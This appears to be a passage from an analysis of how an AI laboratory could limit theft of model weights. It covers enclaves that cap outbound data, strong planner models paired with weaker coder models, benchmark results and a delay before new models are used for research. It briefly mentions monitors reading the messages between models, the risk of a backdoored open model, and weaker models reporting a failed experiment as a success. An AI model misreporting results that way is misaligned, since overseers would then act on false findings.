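In the simplest method, an arithmetic coder compresses text by using a language model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes. A receiver with the same model can rebuild the text exactly. An open model with 7 billion parameters shrank chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their original size, or to 0.09 with a small add-on trained on their topic. Such an add-on cut the ratio for code and technical text from 0.28 to 0.10.

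These ratios are relative to tokens stored as compact numbers. Compared with plain text at 4 bytes per token, a ratio of 0.10 is roughly a 21-fold reduction, so the tenfold compression assumed earlier for the agents' text looks cautious. In practice, sender and receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a small rounding difference can make the rest of a message unreadable.

Text can be compressed further if only its meaning has to be preserved. Full solutions to competition mathematics problems compressed to 0.073 of their size. When Opus first rewrote them as briefly as possible, they became about four times shorter and compressed to 0.039.

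The third method resembles the game Twenty Questions:

1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether the third step is correct.
3. Opus answers each question with a single bit.
4. Haiku revises its solution in the light of the ten answers.

Even the questions don't have to be sent, because the sender can run its own copy of Haiku and get the same ones. This hardly matters for an enclave, since the cap applies only to outbound data.

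The table covers problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed. It gives the percentage that Haiku got right after the ten questions. In the first column of results, Haiku answered its own questions, which shows how much it gains from checking its work alone.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
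| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

The paper reports that ten bits recover 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Most of that gain did not depend on Opus's answers. Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 21 percent of the gap with Opus's answers and 19 percent with its own. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which nobody has in real research. Raising the number of questions from 10 to 100 produced only small, inconsistent gains.

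The failures suggest caution about giving debugging to weaker models. On programming tasks, Haiku often asked about type hints or unusual inputs when its bug was somewhere else. On an algebra problem, it checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, and Opus confirmed each step. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, the share of programming problems recovered rose to about half, so a weaker model's main difficulty may be choosing what to ask.

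Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered design based on this method. The more capable a model is, the stricter its limit on outbound data. The most capable model sends only yes-or-no answers, and a smaller gateway model writes the full text that people read. They also suggest having the small model write several candidate answers and the strong one pick the best. To choose among 16 research plans, the strong model would send four bits.

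Limiting the strongest model to one-bit answers would protect its weights extremely well. If each of the 30,000 agents asked ten questions a minute, the answers would total 54 megabytes a day, and even weights compressed to 625 gigabytes would take about 32 years to leak. The limit would do much less to reduce the number of copies. Even if each agent asked only one question a minute, the strongest model would have to answer 500 a second. If it reasoned for 1,000 tokens on each, it would write a third as much as the 30,000 agents do, and the laboratory would need 50 replicas of it.

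### One model chooses the experiments, another runs them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, tests the division of labour more realistically. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A fixed Coder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, much like a model in an enclave that exchanges only plans and reports with the outside.

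There are eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The benchmark compares models with the best attempt by human experts, who worked through the same Coder. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs,

both counted up to the same score. Opus 5.5 reached 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 4.8 reached 0.84 as the Researcher. The Coder was Opus 4.8 in both cases, so replacing only the model that chose the experiments made the research about 2.7 times as efficient. This is the best evidence for the proposal, because the laboratory gets a large benefit from a better planner while an older model does all the coding.

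Jaffe and Sherburn also had a single Opus 4.8 agent do both jobs, to test whether splitting the work hurts performance. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the pair. The interval around that comparison is wide enough to include a loss of about 30 percent from splitting or a much larger gain. The pair cost $190 a run, nearly twice the single agent's $101, partly because other models monitored the messages between the pair.

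The benchmark does not show whether Opus 5.5 would have done better still with a newer Coder or by writing the code itself. It also pairs one Researcher with one Coder. If the two wrote equal amounts, the strongest model would produce half of the tokens, and the laboratory would need 75 replicas. The benchmark does not cover one planner directing 19 coders, so that arrangement would need its own test.

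A laboratory may also find it hard to keep the planner's share small, since more thinking improves the plans. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38 percent and the total cost by 53 percent, though the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. Extra thinking costs little compared with the chips for experiments, so researchers would have good reason to ask for more of it.

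Some of the planner's work is also still beyond the best models. *TasteVal* normally gives the model a problem and a reliable score. When it withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Choosing which problem to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. With 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A laboratory that reserves its strongest model for planning may therefore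 still need people to choose the research direction.

### How far apart the models are

The arrangement makes most sense if the strongest model is clearly better at planning and the next strongest is nearly as good at everything else. Anthropic's models don't fit that pattern neatly. On the seven *TasteVal* tasks that both models accepted, Opus 5.5 scored 2.25 and Fable 5.1, which is one tier higher, scored 1.68. The intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the higher-tier model is better at choosing experiments.

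Second-tier models are also very good at execution. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reports that Opus 5.5 beat experts' programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led an October 2026 index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with 68.90 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a lower tier than Opus, scored 67.04 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63.13 percent. The index tests general work in fields such as finance and software, and a small gap there could be larger on week-long research projects.

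A laboratory can also make up for a weaker planner by spending more. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to think longer was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5, but its runs cost 42 percent more in total. A company worried about theft might find the extra cost worth paying if it meant the newest model could stay in storage.

Using weaker models for execution could save many more chips. Li and Bye estimate that a chip can serve 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on a frontier model. Even if a model of that size needed ten attempts for every one by the strongest model, it would use no more chips.

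### More attempts, more checking

Repeated attempts help only if one eventually succeeds and somebody can tell which. *CodeTaste* tested whether coding agents could reorganise existing programs the way human developers had, using 100 large changes from open-source projects. With detailed instructions, the best agent scored up to 69.6 percent for how closely its work matched the human changes. When the agents knew only roughly where to look and had to find the change themselves, the best scored 7.9 percent. A plan of one or two sentences would therefore leave a weaker model with much of the work it does worst. A detailed plan avoids this, but the strongest model has to write it and probably has to read a lot of code first.

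Suppose that planning and judging take the original 5 percent, and that the strongest model also takes over a tenth of the remaining work because the weaker models get stuck. Its share is then 14.5 percent. If the weaker models also need twice as many attempts and the strongest model judges each of them, its share is 19.5 percent. The last two columns use the earlier formula, with a 5 percent yearly chance of a flaw shared by all replicas and a separate risk p for each one:

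| Work done by the strongest model | Share of tokens | Replicas | Risk of theft if p = 0.1% | Risk of theft if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 150 | 18.2% | 6.4% |
| Planning and judging | 5% | 8 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Also a tenth of the rest | 14.5% | 22 | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Also judging twice as many attempts | 19.5% | 30 | 7.8% | 5.3% |

Even in the most pessimistic row, the laboratory needs only a fifth of the original replicas. But if the machines are well protected, the risk of theft falls by only about one percentage point in any of these cases. The laboratory would then gain more from the tighter cap on outbound data and from the smaller site, which would need at most a fifth of the power.

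A planner that judges experiments from reports may build on a mistake, because a weaker model may misinterpret an experiment or describe a failed one as a success. In *TasteVal*, a monitor read every report before the Researcher saw it. The strongest model could also read the complete record of a random sample of experiments. Reading 5 percent of the weaker agents' text would take the capacity of about one to two and a half replicas, which is little compared with the capacity that months of work on a false result would waste.

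### Doing without the newest model

A simpler option is to keep the newest model out of capabilities research altogether, at least for a while. Anthropic began an experiment of this kind in November 2026. Its chief executive announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also argues for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. It may lengthen the wait later.

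The stated purpose is to prevent AI models from building their successors without human involvement, and protection from theft is at most a side benefit. Other internal uses can continue during the two weeks, so some copies will be running, but the laboratory doesn't need a full research fleet on the first day and has time to prepare the machines. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Clusters like these would suit a few guarded planning replicas.

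If a laboratory replaces its best model every four months, the fourteen-day wait takes up 12 percent of a model's useful life. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which would take up half to three-quarters. The previous model would then do the capabilities research for much of the year.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, of how much time such measures cost:

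| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to each new model. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the group's model, this postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by an estimated 2 to 3 days only, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues while training is postponed. The waiting period causes a longer delay because it keeps the new model, the best available researcher, out of the research.

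*TasteVal* allows another rough estimate. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. If that trend held inside laboratories, a planner two weeks behind the newest would be about 10 percent less efficient with experiments, and one three months behind would be half as efficient. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so a three-month lag would lower it by about 13 percent. For a company short of chips, the loss of efficiency would matter more than the loss of quality.

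Whether a rival would overtake the company depends on how close the race is. Amodei describes US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a lead of that size could wait two weeks without losing it, but a 90-day wait that its rivals didn't share might use up the whole lead. Abstaining is easier to sustain for short periods or under a rule that also binds rivals. When OpenAI confined its Astra model in August, it soon found other uses for most of the affected chips, but a company that gives up a better planner loses more from weaker planning than from idle chips.

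A laboratory can avoid most of this loss by running eight guarded replicas of the newest model. *TasteVal* suggests that the laboratory can keep much of the benefit if the newest model does the planning and an older model writes the code. It could start working this way as soon as the guarded site is ready.

### The weaker models are worth stealing too

All of this assumes the laboratory can run its weaker models somewhere less protected. The SL5 draft's strictest rules apply to every model above a capability threshold that the company sets, and a laboratory's second-best model may well exceed it. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their layered design might add nothing if every model beyond a certain size is extremely dangerous.

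A thief who stole only Opus 4.8 and used it for both planning and coding would get about a third of the efficiency achieved when Opus 5.5 planned and Opus 4.8 coded. That would still be very valuable to a state with plenty of chips but no comparable model. The weaker models would also receive the strongest model's plans, which might contain the laboratory's best ideas in a few hundred words. Their network therefore needs protection, such as the air gap in the SL5 draft, even if their weights don't.

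If the weaker model also needs an enclave, the laboratory loses most of the saving in copies but may keep much of the saving in space. By Li and Bye's ratio, a model the size of DeepSeek's could run the other 28,500 agents on 3 to 13 racks. Adding the eight racks for planning gives a total of at most 21, instead of 150. The laboratory could also use an open model for the coding. Anyone can already download its weights, so the laboratory would not need to protect them from theft, but it would have to trust code from a model that another company trained and that might contain a hidden backdoor.
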